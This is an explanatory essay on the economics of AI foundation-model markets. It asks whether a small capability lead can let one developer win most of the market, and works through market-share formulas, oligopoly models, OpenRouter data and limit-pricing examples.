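# Why the best AI model may take most of the market

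## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once, at high cost, and then uses for many tasks, such as writing software, translating text or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. Developers, the companies that train foundation models, compete on price, speed and capability. Capability means how well a model scores on a stated set of tests.

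Many people expect competition among AI developers to end with one dominant firm. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026) called a winner-take-all race the dominant storyline in AI. The economic argument is that a small lead in quality can bring a developer most of the market, whereas a manufacturer with slightly more factories or machines than its rivals sells only slightly more goods. In a milder version, called winner-take-most, the leader's share is still far out of proportion to its lead in quality, but some customers stay with rivals.

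### Who sells what

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides the chain into chips, cloud data centres, data, foundation models and applications. Some companies work in several parts of the chain, such as Google, which trains models, rents out computing power and sells applications.

Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, is a business of its own. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer may run its own model, let a cloud company run it, or do both. When the developer keeps the model's trained parameters (its weights) private, customers can usually buy access from only one or a few suppliers. An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Fourteen such models each had at least ten competing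 hosts in late 2025.

Ordinary users mostly use these models through chatbots, either free or by monthly subscription. Businesses more often connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Suppliers quote a price per million tokens and charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model generates. Application builders, the companies that build products using someone else's model, pay this way.

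Customers buy more than a model's weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats the weights as one input to a service that also includes tools, serving capacity and contractual assurance. A developer can therefore have the best model without selling the best product.

### The claim in its strongest form

*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a small lead in capability is enough to win the whole market. A worker who uses AI performs at the worker's own skill level or at the AI's, whichever is higher. Workers less skilled than the weaker of two AI models therefore all value each one at its capability minus its price, so they all choose the same one. The leader can then charge its limit price, the highest price that loses no customers to a rival selling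 at cost. A smaller lead means a smaller profit per customer, but the leader still has all the customers.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues against any winner-take-all outcome on the grounds that models have become a commodity, meaning that buyers treat them as interchangeable. He and colleagues' own equations give a similar result when two models are exactly equal: both prices fall to cost and the customers split evenly. Both sides can therefore accept that buyers switch quickly to the best offer, and they disagree only about whether anyone has a lead. A more basic objection is that buyers do not switch quickly, even when a better offer exists.

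The strong claim depends on four premises: a trained model can serve every customer, buyers compare models and pick the best value, small capability gaps matter to them, and the leader can meet the demand.

The case for one model serving everyone is that the average cost per request falls as the model handles more requests. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is a fixed cost, the same whether the model answers one request or a trillion. It is also a sunk cost, since Google cannot get the money back. The marginal cost, which is the cost of answering one more request, is small by comparison. In November 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens of text from its GPT-4o model, a price that Korinek and Vipra put close to the cost of inference. The model's weights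 are non-rival, meaning that one more customer can use them without leaving less for the others.

Each request occupies chips for a time, and a developer that runs short of them must turn customers away, raise its price or slow its service, however good its model is. He and colleagues let the marginal cost fall to zero on the ground that computing power for inference is abundant. Without that assumption, data centre capacity limits the leader's share, and this is the kind of physical limit that the argument was supposed to avoid.

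Buyers looking for the best value weigh quality against price, so they may not choose the best model. The strong claim also assumes what economists call vertical differentiation, in which all buyers agree which product is better. Under horizontal differentiation, buyers disagree because their needs or tastes differ. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every kind of use and that models with similar test scores came first in different applications, which is indirect evidence of some horizontal differentiation. Habit and engineering work can also keep buyers from switching to a better model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that two equally capable models can perform differently inside the same application, because a company that switches may have to adapt its software and rewrite its instructions to the model.

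Korinek and Vipra give an example of a small gap from November 2024, when users of a public ranking site compared answers from pairs of models. OpenAI's top model was 37 points ahead of the runner-up, Google's, which meant it had a 55.3% chance of giving the better answer to any one request. A company about to send a million requests to one supplier might reasonably choose OpenAI's model if everything else were equal, but someone who asks a few questions a week might never notice the difference.

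### Two meanings of "discontinuous"

People can mean two things when they call competition in AI discontinuous, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of the other.

People who make this claim may mean that a small difference in quality can cause a large jump in market share. Suppose one model scores 100 and its rival 99, and every customer uses the first. The rival then releases a version that scores 101, an improvement of about 2%, and every customer switches to it.

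Or they may mean that quality itself jumps, because a new release is much better than any earlier model or can do a task that none of them could. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes models as moving ahead in leaps. Demirer and colleagues measure quality with a composite of test scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.08 and its successor GPT-4 scored 0.24. OpenAI's o1, an early model built to reason at length before answering, later produced a jump of comparable size. The reasoning models that followed it brought smaller gains.

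Only the jump in share bears on the claim about small leads. If a developer scores three times as high as its only rival and takes three quarters of the sales, its share is merely proportional to its score, which isn't evidence of anything unusual about buyers. Cases where the scores are close but the shares are far apart are more informative. Cases where a small gain in score lets a model finish a job it would otherwise fail are harder to interpret, because the model's value to the buyer jumps even though its score does not.

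### A formula for market share

One formula covers both the factory case and the AI case:

s_i = k_i^θ / Σ k_m^θ

Here s_i is the market share of firm i, and k_i is its capacity or the capability of its model. The denominator sums over all firms m in the market. The exponent θ, the share sensitivity, sets how sharply share responds to k. When θ is 1, shares are proportional to k. As θ grows, the leader's share approaches the whole market.

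Two standard measures describe how concentrated the result is. The Herfindahl index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same concentration. The table applies all this to two firms with k of 100 and 90.

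| θ | Leader's share | Rival's share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 5,014 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 42.2% | 5,123 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 8,067 | 1.24 |

The ratio of the two shares is (100/90)^θ. At θ = 20 that is about 8.2, which gives the leader 89% of the market. This looks like winner-take-most, but the leader's share depends heavily on the size of its lead. Against a rival at 99, the same θ gives the leader only 55%, and θ would have to be about 210 to bring its share back to 89%. The strongest form of the claim, that any lead wins every customer, requires an infinite θ.

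The leader's share also depends on the number of close rivals. If there are four firms at 90 instead of one, and θ is still 20, the leader's share drops from 89% to 67%. Several followers can therefore together take a third of sales even in a market that is quite sensitive to quality.

The formula has a weakness when k is a test score. Factory capacity has a natural zero, and doubling it doubles output, but test scores lack these properties. Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on their index may represent a different improvement from a rise from 60 to 61. Squaring every score would keep the models in the same order but halve the θ that fits the same sales, so a value of θ means little without knowing which index it belongs to.

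*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a logit model, a standard tool for estimating how buyers choose among products. In this model, market share depends on the differences between capability scores, not their ratios, and the zero of the capability scale is GPT-4o's level in May 2024. Apart from price, which the simple formula omits, the model is the same formula with k equal to the exponential of the score. A lower price can offset a considerable disadvantage in capability.

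The formula also does not determine the size of the market. The Smith School reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing. This is compatible with any value of θ, because a developer can lose share and still sell more each month when total demand is rising.

### OpenRouter as a source of data

Market shares in AI are hard to observe, and much of the public evidence comes from one company, OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to other companies' models. Its home page, *The Unified Interface For Every Model*, listed more than 500 models from over 80 providers in September 2026. With one account, a customer can switch between developers' models by changing one line of code. OpenRouter charges the supplier's price plus a fee, which Demirer and colleagues put at 5.5% on purchases of credit. It also publishes how many tokens each model handles, and Zhang and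 colleagues reconstructed those figures week by week. The weekly total rose from about 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026.

Few markets offer researchers data this detailed, but the customers are not typical. Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young companies and start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use in their data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the data leave out large enterprises that negotiate their own contracts and the model developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. The remaining customers are the buyers most sensitive to price and capability.

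This selection probably makes a θ estimated from OpenRouter too high for the market as a whole, because buyers who can switch in a minute will respond more sharply to a better model than a bank that has spent months testing its current one. It may also make measured concentration too low. A company that has settled on one developer has little reason to pay a fee for access to hundreds of alternatives, and if it buys directly from that developer, its purchases don't appear in the data.

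A supplier's measured market share can depend as much on the unit of measurement as on the choice of customers. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary by a technology investor, put Anthropic at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. The shares differ because cheap models process enormous amounts of text for little money. Anthropic therefore looks like one supplier among several when measured by tokens, but a dominant one when measured by revenue.

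OpenRouter also has a stake in the question. When it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August, OpenRouter (2026) said it had started in 2023 from the belief that no single model would win every task. Aubakirova and colleagues, three of whom work at the company, conclude from its data that variety is a fundamental property of the market, though they acknowledge that the data don't cover enterprise use or privately hosted models. Demirer and colleagues partly addressed this gap by comparing many of their OpenRouter results with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers probably include more established firms. But Azure offered a narrower choice of models, so its records also have a selection problem.

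## Why sales follow capacity in markets built on physical capital

Factories, trucks and aircraft are rival capital, meaning that while one customer uses them, nobody else can. *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a truck, which can't drive two routes at once, and a mill, which can't make steel pipe in two places.

Suppose one firm has 100 machines and its rival has 90. Each machine makes one unit a day, and 190 customers each want one unit a day. Even if every customer prefers the first firm, it can serve only 100 of them, and the other 90 buy from the rival. The first firm therefore has 52.6% of sales, the same as its share of the machines. If k is the number of machines, θ in the market-share formula is 1.

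The result depends on enough demand to keep all the machines busy. If there were only 150 customers, the preferred firm would still sell 100 units but its rival would sell only 50, and the θ that fits those sales would be about 6.6. So to claim that θ is near 1 for physical capital, we need to explain why firms don't usually have many idle machines. The obvious reason is that machines cost money, so a firm that expects some of them to stand idle will buy fewer. Two standard models of competition, published about 150 years apart, show what happens when firms reason this way.

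### Cournot competition

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published the first model in 1838. In it, two firms each decide how much to produce without knowing the other's choice. They then bring their output to market, and the price settles at the level where buyers take all of it.

In a simple example, two firms sell identical goods at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is their total output, q₁ + q₂. The first firm's cost is 10 per unit and the second's is 12. The first firm's profit is (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. Similarly, the second firm's profit is highest when q₂ = (88 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold only when the first firm produces 30.67 units and the second produces 28.67. The price is then 40.67, and the firms' market shares are 51.7% and 48.3%.

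The cheaper firm could make more, but it has no reason to. Another unit would sell for about 40 but lower the price by 1 on the 30 or so units the firm already sells. Revenue would rise by about 10, which is what the unit costs to make.

The second firm's costs are 20% higher, yet it sells only 6.5% less, partly because of the numbers chosen. In this example each firm's output equals its profit margin per unit, and a cost gap of 2 is small beside margins of about 30. If demand were P = 20 − Q, the price would be 14, the margins would be 4 and 2, and the lower-cost firm would have two thirds of the market. Cournot competition softens a cost advantage, but how much depends on the size of the advantage relative to the margins.

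### Building capacity first and setting prices later

Nobody sets the price in Cournot's model. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected in an 1883 review of Cournot's book that firms set prices and buyers go to whichever firm is cheapest. This assumption gives a very different result, because a firm that undercuts its rival by a penny wins all the customers.

*Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) combines Cournot's competition in quantities with Bertrand's competition in prices. In the model, two identical firms first build capacity. Each then sees what the other has built, and both set prices at the same time. Buyers go to the cheaper firm first, and those it can't serve turn to the other. In the only equilibrium outcome, where neither firm could do better by changing its own choices, each firm builds just enough capacity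 to produce the Cournot quantity, charges the Cournot price and sells everything it can make.

A firm that is already selling all it can produce gains nothing by cutting its price. Suppose demand is again P = 100 − Q, production costs nothing once the machines exist, and the firms have built capacity for 30 and 27 units. Both charge 43 and sell out. If the larger firm raised its price to 44, it would sell 29 units for 1,276 instead of 30 units for 1,290. If it cut its price, it would sell the same 30 units for less. The firm with 10% less capacity sells 10% less, so θ is exactly 1.

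Firms sometimes misjudge demand and build too much. Kreps and Scheinkman show that no fixed pair of prices is then stable, because each firm wants to undercut a high price and abandon a very low one. In equilibrium, the firms pick their prices at random from a range, and the larger firm tends to pick higher ones. Their limits on each firm's revenue imply that the larger firm's share of expected revenue never exceeds its share of capacity. With capacities of 60 and 50, for example, expected revenues are 625 and 521, so the larger firm has 54.5% of both capacity and expected revenue. Moderate overbuilding lowers both firms' profits without giving the larger firm a disproportionate share of revenue.

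The proof assumes that firms have the same costs and sell identical goods, and that an extra unit of capacity costs something, although this cost can be tiny compared with the cost of production. The result also depends on the rule that buyers go to the cheapest firm first. Kreps and Scheinkman mention a conjecture that uncertain demand would change the result dramatically, and they didn't intend the model to describe a real industry. They call it "witless to argue in the abstract" whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on the details of each market. A later paper, *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games*, extends the result to products that are not identical, though only under certain conditions.

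Unequal costs are a bigger problem, because the lower-cost firm can build enough capacity to serve everyone, set its price at the rival's cost and take the whole market. *Capacity-Constrained Price Competition when Unit Costs Differ* (Deneckere and Kovenock, 1988) shows when the firm gains by doing this. If capacity costs almost nothing and demand is linear, the Cournot result holds as long as the lower-cost firm earns at least as much under Cournot as it would by pricing the rival out. With costs of 10 and 12, it earns 940 under Cournot. Pricing the rival out would mean selling 88 units at a margin of 2, for a profit of 176, so it is much better off sharing the market.

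Pricing the rival out becomes the leader's better choice only when the rival's cost rises above 28, almost three times the leader's. If the rival's cost is between 28 and 55, the price the leader would charge as a monopolist, there is no equilibrium in which both firms settle on definite capacities. This exception disappears once capacity is expensive enough. For straight-line demand, Deneckere and Kovenock calculated a threshold, equal to 7.5 per unit of capacity in this example, above which firms always build the Cournot quantities. Since factories and aircraft are expensive, sharing the market is the more plausible outcome for most physical industries, at least when the firms' costs are fairly close.

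### Evidence from airlines

Airlines offer a check on these models because researchers apply the same formula to them, with k as the number of flights an airline runs on a route. *Price of Airline Frequency Competition* (Vaze and Barnhart, 2010) reports that most estimates of the exponent fall between 1.3 and 1.7. With an exponent of 1.5, an airline with ten daily flights against a rival's nine would attract 53.9% of passengers, compared with 52.6% if shares were proportional to flights.

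The exponent is probably above 1 because an extra flight adds a departure time as well as seats, which makes the airline more convenient for everyone on the route. Some of the effect therefore comes from a better product. But seats still limit sales. Suppose 1,500 people want to fly a route on which one airline has ten flights, its rival has five, and each aircraft has 100 seats. With an exponent of 1.5, the formula would give the larger airline 1,108 passengers, but it can carry only 1,000. Vaze and Barnhart include this limit in their model by setting each airline's passenger count to the formula's result or the airline's number of seats, whichever is smaller.

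The more-than-proportional effect has also been fragile. Vaze and Barnhart cite a study by Button and Drexler that found some evidence of it in the early 1990s but a roughly proportional relationship by the early 2000s. *Does the S-Curve Still Exist?*, by the McKinsey analysts Binggeli and Pompeo (2006), looked at American domestic routes in 2004 and found that the effect was still strong where only established airlines competed. It collapsed on routes where they faced low-cost carriers, which made up 56% of revenue on competitive routes. Binggeli and Pompeo attribute this to passengers who care more about fares than schedules, but they call their analysis "not fully conclusive", and it covers a single year. Even an exponent of 1.7 is far below the θ that would let a slightly larger firm take most of a market.

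### What happens without a capacity limit

Now suppose that the two firms with costs of 10 and 12 can each serve any number of customers at those costs, and that they compete on price. If both charged 40.67, either could win the whole market by charging 40.66, so the price would keep falling. The firm with the higher cost can't go below 12 without losing money, so the other firm charges slightly less than 12 and sells to everyone.

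| | Price | Cheaper firm's sales | Costlier firm's sales | Cheaper firm's share | Cheaper firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot competition | 40.67 | 30.67 | 28.67 | 51.7% | 940 |
| Price competition, no capacity limit | 12 | 88 | 0 | 100% | 176 |

The goods, the buyers and the costs are the same in both rows, but in the second row the size of the leader's cost advantage no longer affects its market share. If its cost were 11.99 instead of 10, it would still sell all 88 units, although its profit would fall to less than 1. The strong claim about AI relies on this discontinuity, which can also occur in a market for an ordinary good such as bricks.

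The winner also earns less than a fifth of what it earned when it shared the market. Given the choice, a firm would rather share the market under a capacity limit, which is why the firms in Kreps and Scheinkman's model don't build more capacity. Taking every customer is worth most to a firm with a large advantage, or to one that can't commit itself and its rival to selling less.

### Capital that many customers can use at once

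Some kinds of capital have no such limit. The economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake made this a central point of their work on intangible capital, which includes software, designs, brands and operating methods. In *Capitalism without capital*, a lecture based on their book of the same name, Haskel (2019) gives the example of Starbucks's operating manual. Once the company has written the manual in Chinese, it can use it in all of its more than 1,200 stores in China. Haskel calls this property scalability, and notes that intangible capital is less likely to run into capacity limits in the short run.

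*Restarting the Future* (2022), a Productivity Puzzles podcast interview about the two economists' second book, compares a taxi company with Uber. A taxi company that owns its cars has to buy or lease more of them to serve another city, whereas Uber can use the same scheduling algorithm everywhere. The comparison slightly overstates Uber's advantage, because each ride still needs a car and a driver, which are as rival as any taxi. Uber doesn't have to buy or lease the cars because other people supply them, but it can grow only as fast as those people sign up.

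Crouzet and colleagues argue that the defining feature of intangible capital is that it consists of information, which has to be stored in something, such as a document, a computer or an employee's head. A firm can use the same information in many places at once if it can copy whatever stores it. How well this works depends on the storage. Software can be copied perfectly, unlike a skill that exists only in the heads of a few engineers.

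They therefore treat non-rivalry as a matter of degree, from 0 (fully rival) to 1 (fully non-rival). If a firm has four plants and 12 units of a fully rival asset, the plants have to divide it, and each gets 3 units on average. If the asset is fully non-rival, each plant can use all 12. Between these extremes, giving one plant another unit reduces what the others can use, but by less than one unit. Payroll software is near the non-rival end. A luxury brand is close to the rival end, since a company can't also use it to sell household cleaning products.

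A foundation model's weights are among the most non-rival forms of capital, because a developer can copy them to every data centre it uses. *AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts AI systems, which can often serve many users at once, with conventional capital, which is often limited by physical capacity. The chips that run the weights are conventional capital in this sense.

Non-rival capital, such as a design, doesn't remove the capacity limit by itself, because almost every product also needs something rival, such as a factory. Crouzet and colleagues' model assumes that a firm can rent as much physical capital as it wants at a constant cost. Under that assumption, a firm with a better design can serve the whole market, because it can always rent another factory at the going rate. If factories are scarce, the firm can sell only what it has the capacity to make, however good the design is.

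When a firm can easily copy information, its rivals often can too, a property that Crouzet and colleagues call limited excludability. As a firm expands, more workers and customers see how its product works, so imitation becomes easier. Haskel gives the example of the iPhone, after which almost all smartphones started to look like Apple's. Patents, copyright and secrecy can slow imitation. A non-rival asset gives its owner a large market share only as long as rivals can't use it or something equally good.

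Non-rivalry tends to favour large firms when the owner can keep the asset exclusive, because the largest firm can spread the fixed cost of creating it over the most sales. Two firms may even merge so that they pay for one brand or one piece of software instead of two. Crouzet and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that listed American companies with more intangible capital had larger market shares. This correlation could also arise because successful firms have more money to spend on software and brands. *Intangible Capital, Firm Scope, and Growth* (Eberly, Crouzet and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model by the same group, in which better technology widens the range of what each firm does, raises concentration and reduces the number of new firms.

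### Physical monopolies and crowded intangible markets

Some physical industries, such as railways and power grids, tend towards monopoly rather than a split market. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could.

Suppose a railway line costs $1,000 a day to own and maintain, each passenger adds $1, and 500 people travel each day. With one line, the average cost is $3 per passenger. If a second company builds a line beside the first and takes half the passengers, the average cost rises to $5. Each company also has a reason to cut its fares towards $1 to fill its empty seats, and at that price neither can pay for its track. Eventually, one is likely to fail or buy the other.

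Until a railway track becomes crowded, it is almost non-rival, meaning that one more passenger, or even one more train, leaves nearly as much room for everyone else. Similarly, the wires along a street can usually supply another house without cutting off the neighbours. Monopolies built on tracks and wires are local, however. A railway can dominate the route between two cities and have no customers in the next country, whereas an AI developer can sell access to the same model weights almost anywhere.

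Electricity also shows that high fixed costs are not enough to create a monopoly. Crouzet and colleagues observe that nuclear plants, like software, are expensive to create and cheap to run. But a nuclear plant has a maximum output, and any demand beyond it has to be met from somewhere else. In many countries, dozens of power stations compete to sell electricity through a single grid. Stations and grids are both physical, but only the grid can serve the whole market by itself.

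There are plenty of exceptions among intangible goods as well, because non-rivalry lets one seller serve everybody but doesn't make everybody want the same product. A publisher can sell any number of copies of the best novel of the year, and a studio can do the same with a song or a phone game. Yet thousands of novels, songs and games find buyers, because people's tastes differ and because someone who has just finished one novel usually wants a different one next.

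Sales can also be very uneven in a market with many sellers. Zhang and colleagues studied models from 41 developers on OpenRouter and found that in the median week, the ten best-selling model versions took 88% of the platform's paid revenue.

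## How a small quality lead can win every customer

*The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by Sherwin Rosen of the University of Chicago, gives a well-known explanation of how a small difference in quality can become a large difference in sales. Rosen asked why top entertainers earn far more than those just below them, when most of the audience can detect only minor differences. His answer, as summarised in Clement's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (2002), is that a lesser performer is an imperfect substitute for a better one, and that performances can be reproduced cheaply.

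Imperfect substitution means more of a worse product doesn't make up for a better one. Rosen observed that hearing a series of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". Cheap reproduction lets one seller reach a huge audience. Before the phonograph, the best singer could fill one hall a night and charge somewhat more per seat than other singers. With records, the same singer can charge more and sell to listeners everywhere. Price and sales both rise with talent, so revenue rises faster than talent.

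Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies this idea to pay in AI companies and gives figures from other jobs. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers, who can serve only one client at a time. Epoch AI also estimates that Taylor Swift earned about $65 million from Spotify in 2025, while four other very popular acts still earned roughly $5 million to $25 million each. The estimate uses the same payment per stream for everyone, so the whole gap comes from the number of plays. It's hard to say how large a quality lead produced that gap, because nobody has a measure of a singer's quality independent of popularity.

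The economists Boldrin and Levine, whose work Clement also summarises, predicted a more extreme outcome, in which the best performer eventually has the whole market. In their model, cheaper copying at first raises all performers' pay at the same rate, then pushes out the least efficient performers as copying gets cheaper still. This happens even under perfect competition, where no performer starts with monopoly power.

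Foundation models meet the condition of cheap reproduction, because one customer's use of the weights doesn't limit another's. Imperfect substitution is less certain, because a weaker model can sometimes make up for lower quality by doing more work. *DeepFinance* (2026) tested models on the kind of research that investors do before a $100 million deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.6% but used more than twice as many tokens. Sonnet still cost less per task, at $6.94 compared with $8.63 for Opus. Where extra computing can close the quality gap, a quality lead is worth no more than the cost of that computing.

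### Why quality competition leaves room for only a few firms

A weaker seller can respond to a stronger one by cutting its price, so the outcome depends on both prices. Shaked and Sutton (1982) analyzed this competition in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, for a market with pure vertical differentiation, in which richer buyers will pay more for the better product. In their model, production costs nothing and everyone buys at most one unit. A buyer's satisfaction is the product's quality multiplied by the income left after paying for it.

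Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $50,000 and $150,000, and two firms sell products of quality 100 and 99. Shaked and Sutton's equations give a price of $833 for the better product and $168 for the weaker one. Everyone who earns more than $66,667 buys the better one, so a quality lead of about 1% wins 83% of the customers and 96% of the revenue. If the weaker product's quality drops to 98, both prices roughly double, but the firms' shares of customers don't change. No single θ in the market-share formula fits both cases, because θ would have to be about 160 in the first and 80 in the second.

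A third firm with an even weaker product would sell nothing, even if it gave the product away. In this model, the best firm always sets a price low enough to attract some buyers with less than half the top income, or $75,000 here. The second-best firm's price would attract even some buyers with less than half of that, or $37,500. Nobody in this market is that poor, so the top two firms serve every buyer. Shaked and Sutton proved that at most two firms can sell anything if the richest buyer has less than four times the income of the poorest. By the same reasoning, only the best firm has customers if the richest buyer has less than twice the income of the poorest.

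More buyers would not make room for a third firm. Twice as many people with the same range of incomes would double both firms' revenue, but they would all still prefer the top two products to the third. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) shows that a limit of this kind exists whenever all buyers would rank the products in the same order if each were sold at the cost of making one more unit. Only a limited number of firms can then charge more than that cost and still have customers, however large the market is and however little it costs to enter.

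Shaked and Sutton called such markets natural oligopolies and expected to find them where firms improve quality mainly through research and development. That is a fixed cost, so a better product may cost little more per unit than a worse one. Training a foundation model is also a fixed cost, but better models may cost more to run. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, found that models built to reason at length cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. A price gap that wide probably reflects higher running costs as well as higher margins. If better models cost much more to run, some buyers would choose a weaker one even when developers sold both at cost, and there would be no fixed limit on the number of firms.

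Buyers also have to be fairly similar. *A simple model of natural oligopoly with an unlimited number of firms* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) points out that the number of firms has a fixed limit only if quality is capped and buyers' willingness to pay falls within a narrow range. Without those two assumptions, the number of firms in the model grows with the market. AI developers sell to both students and investment banks, so this theory alone seems unlikely to imply a strict limit of two or three firms.

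Even in the strict version, the second firm makes a profit. In Shaked and Sutton's model, two firms that can set their own quality choose different levels, because competition between similar products drives prices down. If a third firm enters, all three choose the highest possible quality and earn nothing, so even a small entry cost keeps the third firm out.

### How one model can win every worker

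He and colleagues get a more extreme result because all their buyers value a small improvement equally. They rate workers and AI on the same scale from 0 to 1, by the share of problems each can solve. Suppose the best model scores 0.60 and its rival 0.57. A worker who can solve 20% of problems unaided and one who can solve 50% would both solve 60% with the best model. The first gains much more from using AI, but both solve an extra 3% of problems by choosing the best model over its rival.

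Workers whose skill is above 0.60 don't need either model. Workers between 0.57 and 0.60 get no help from the weaker model. Everyone below 0.57 compares z₁ − r₁ with z₂ − r₂, where z is capability and r is price.

A rival that charges only c, the marginal cost of serving one worker, offers workers z₂ − c, so the leader's limit price is c + z₁ − z₂. If c is zero, the limit price is 0.03. At that price, a worker buys the leader's model only if the worker's own skill is below 0.60 − 0.03, or 0.57. If skills are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 57% of workers buy, all of them from the leader, and the leader earns 0.03 × 0.57, or about 0.017.

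A monopolist would charge much more. At a price of r, it would sell to a fraction 0.60 − r of workers, so its revenue would be r × (0.60 − r). Revenue would be highest, at 0.09, with a price of 0.30, and 30% of workers would buy. The table compares several cases. Where there is a weaker rival, the leader charges just under the price shown.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's price | Workers who buy | Leader's share of buyers | Leader's revenue |
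|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No rival | 0.30 | 30% | 100% | 0.090 |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 57% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57% | 100% | 0.006 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 57% | 100% | 0.017 |
| 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 57% | 100% | 0.034 |

The leader's share jumps from 50% to 100% as soon as it has any lead, but its revenue grows in proportion to its lead. Doubling the lead from 0.03 to 0.06 doubles the price and leaves the number of customers the same, so revenue doubles too.

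### Taking the market without taking the profit

Suppose there are a million workers, and someone who could solve every problem would produce $100,000 a year. With a lead of 0.03, the leader charges just under $3,000 a year, has 570,000 customers and takes in $1.7 billion. A monopolist with the same model would charge $30,000 a year and take in $9 billion from 300,000 customers. If the model cost $2 billion to train and became obsolete after a year, the leader would lose money despite having every customer.

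A monopolist and a leader whose rival is just behind both have a 100% share, so the Herfindahl index is 10,000 in both cases, even though the monopolist's price is ten times as high. Buyers do much better when there is a close rival. The leader's 570,000 customers together produce about $18 billion more than they would without AI, and the leader gets less than a tenth of that.

In this example, the rival holds down the leader's price only if the rival's capability is above 0.30. Below that, the limit price is higher than the price a monopolist would choose, so the leader can ignore the rival. A company can therefore win every customer with a tiny lead, but it needs a large one to earn monopoly profits.

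Limit pricing works the same way when the lead is in cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which AI suppliers compete for a user's requests at a guaranteed level of quality. Almost all requests eventually go to the qualified supplier with the lowest cost, and its average profit per request approaches the difference between its own cost and the next-lowest. A supplier earns no extra profit by offering a better model than the user asked for. This is a mathematical result about a proposed design, but most developers currently set a fixed price per token.

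### Why equally good models are unstable

Now suppose both developers have a model of capability z. With both prices at c, each developer makes no profit on its half of the customers and loses what it spent on training, C(z).

If one company had trained a model better than its rivals' by a small amount ε, it could have charged almost ε above cost and won everyone who was already buying. In the notation of He and colleagues, these buyers are a fraction G(z − c) of workers. The improvement would add about ε × G(z − c) in revenue and about ε × C′(z) in training cost, where C′(z) is the cost of each additional unit of capability. It is profitable whenever G(z − c) is greater than C′(z).

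In the example with a million workers, if two developers are both at 0.57, each has an incentive to reach 0.58 as long as the extra training costs less than about $570 million. A close rival also makes further improvement more valuable to the leader. A leader that improves from 0.60 to 0.61 while its rival is at 0.57 can raise its price by the full value of the improvement, which adds $570 million a year to its revenue. A monopolist making the same improvement would raise its price by only half as much, and its revenue would rise by about $300 million.

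This plausibly explains why developers spend heavily on small improvements. But the model has a more basic problem when two developers are equal. Each loses the entire cost of training, so either would have been better off training nothing, whether or not a small improvement is profitable. Any company that expects to come second faces the same loss, which makes it hard to explain why the rival at 0.57 exists.

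Real developers may end up second because they can't predict exactly how good their own models or their competitors' will be. The second-best model may also have been the best when it came out. Once a company has trained it, the cost is sunk, and the model can hold down the leader's price even if it has no customers. An open-weight model can do the same without any company supporting it.

### Buyers who value capability differently

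Treating AI as a floor under workers' performance assumes that everyone below 0.57 values the lead equally and that anyone more skilled than the model gains nothing from it. In practice, an expert may use a model to save time, and may benefit more than a novice from a better model because they can give it harder problems.

He and colleagues consider this possibility in an appendix. If less-skilled workers value extra capability at least as much as more-skilled ones do, the leader can still shut out a weaker rival with a single model, as long as its price is low enough for the worker who values the lead least. If more-skilled workers value extra capability more, one model may not be enough. The leader can then sell its best model to the more-skilled workers and a cheaper, weaker one to the rest, leaving no profitable opening for a rival.

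He and colleagues conclude that one firm can still win the whole market, but their proof relies on demanding conditions. To rule out a rival with an even better model, they assume that training the flagship costs more than any company, including the leader, could earn from the entire market. To rule out weaker rivals, they have the leader also sell, at cost, a second model that is almost as good as the flagship. Few customers would then pay much extra for the flagship, so the leader would hold the market but make little profit. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the proof leaves open whether a profitable leader could hold the whole market when buyers differ.

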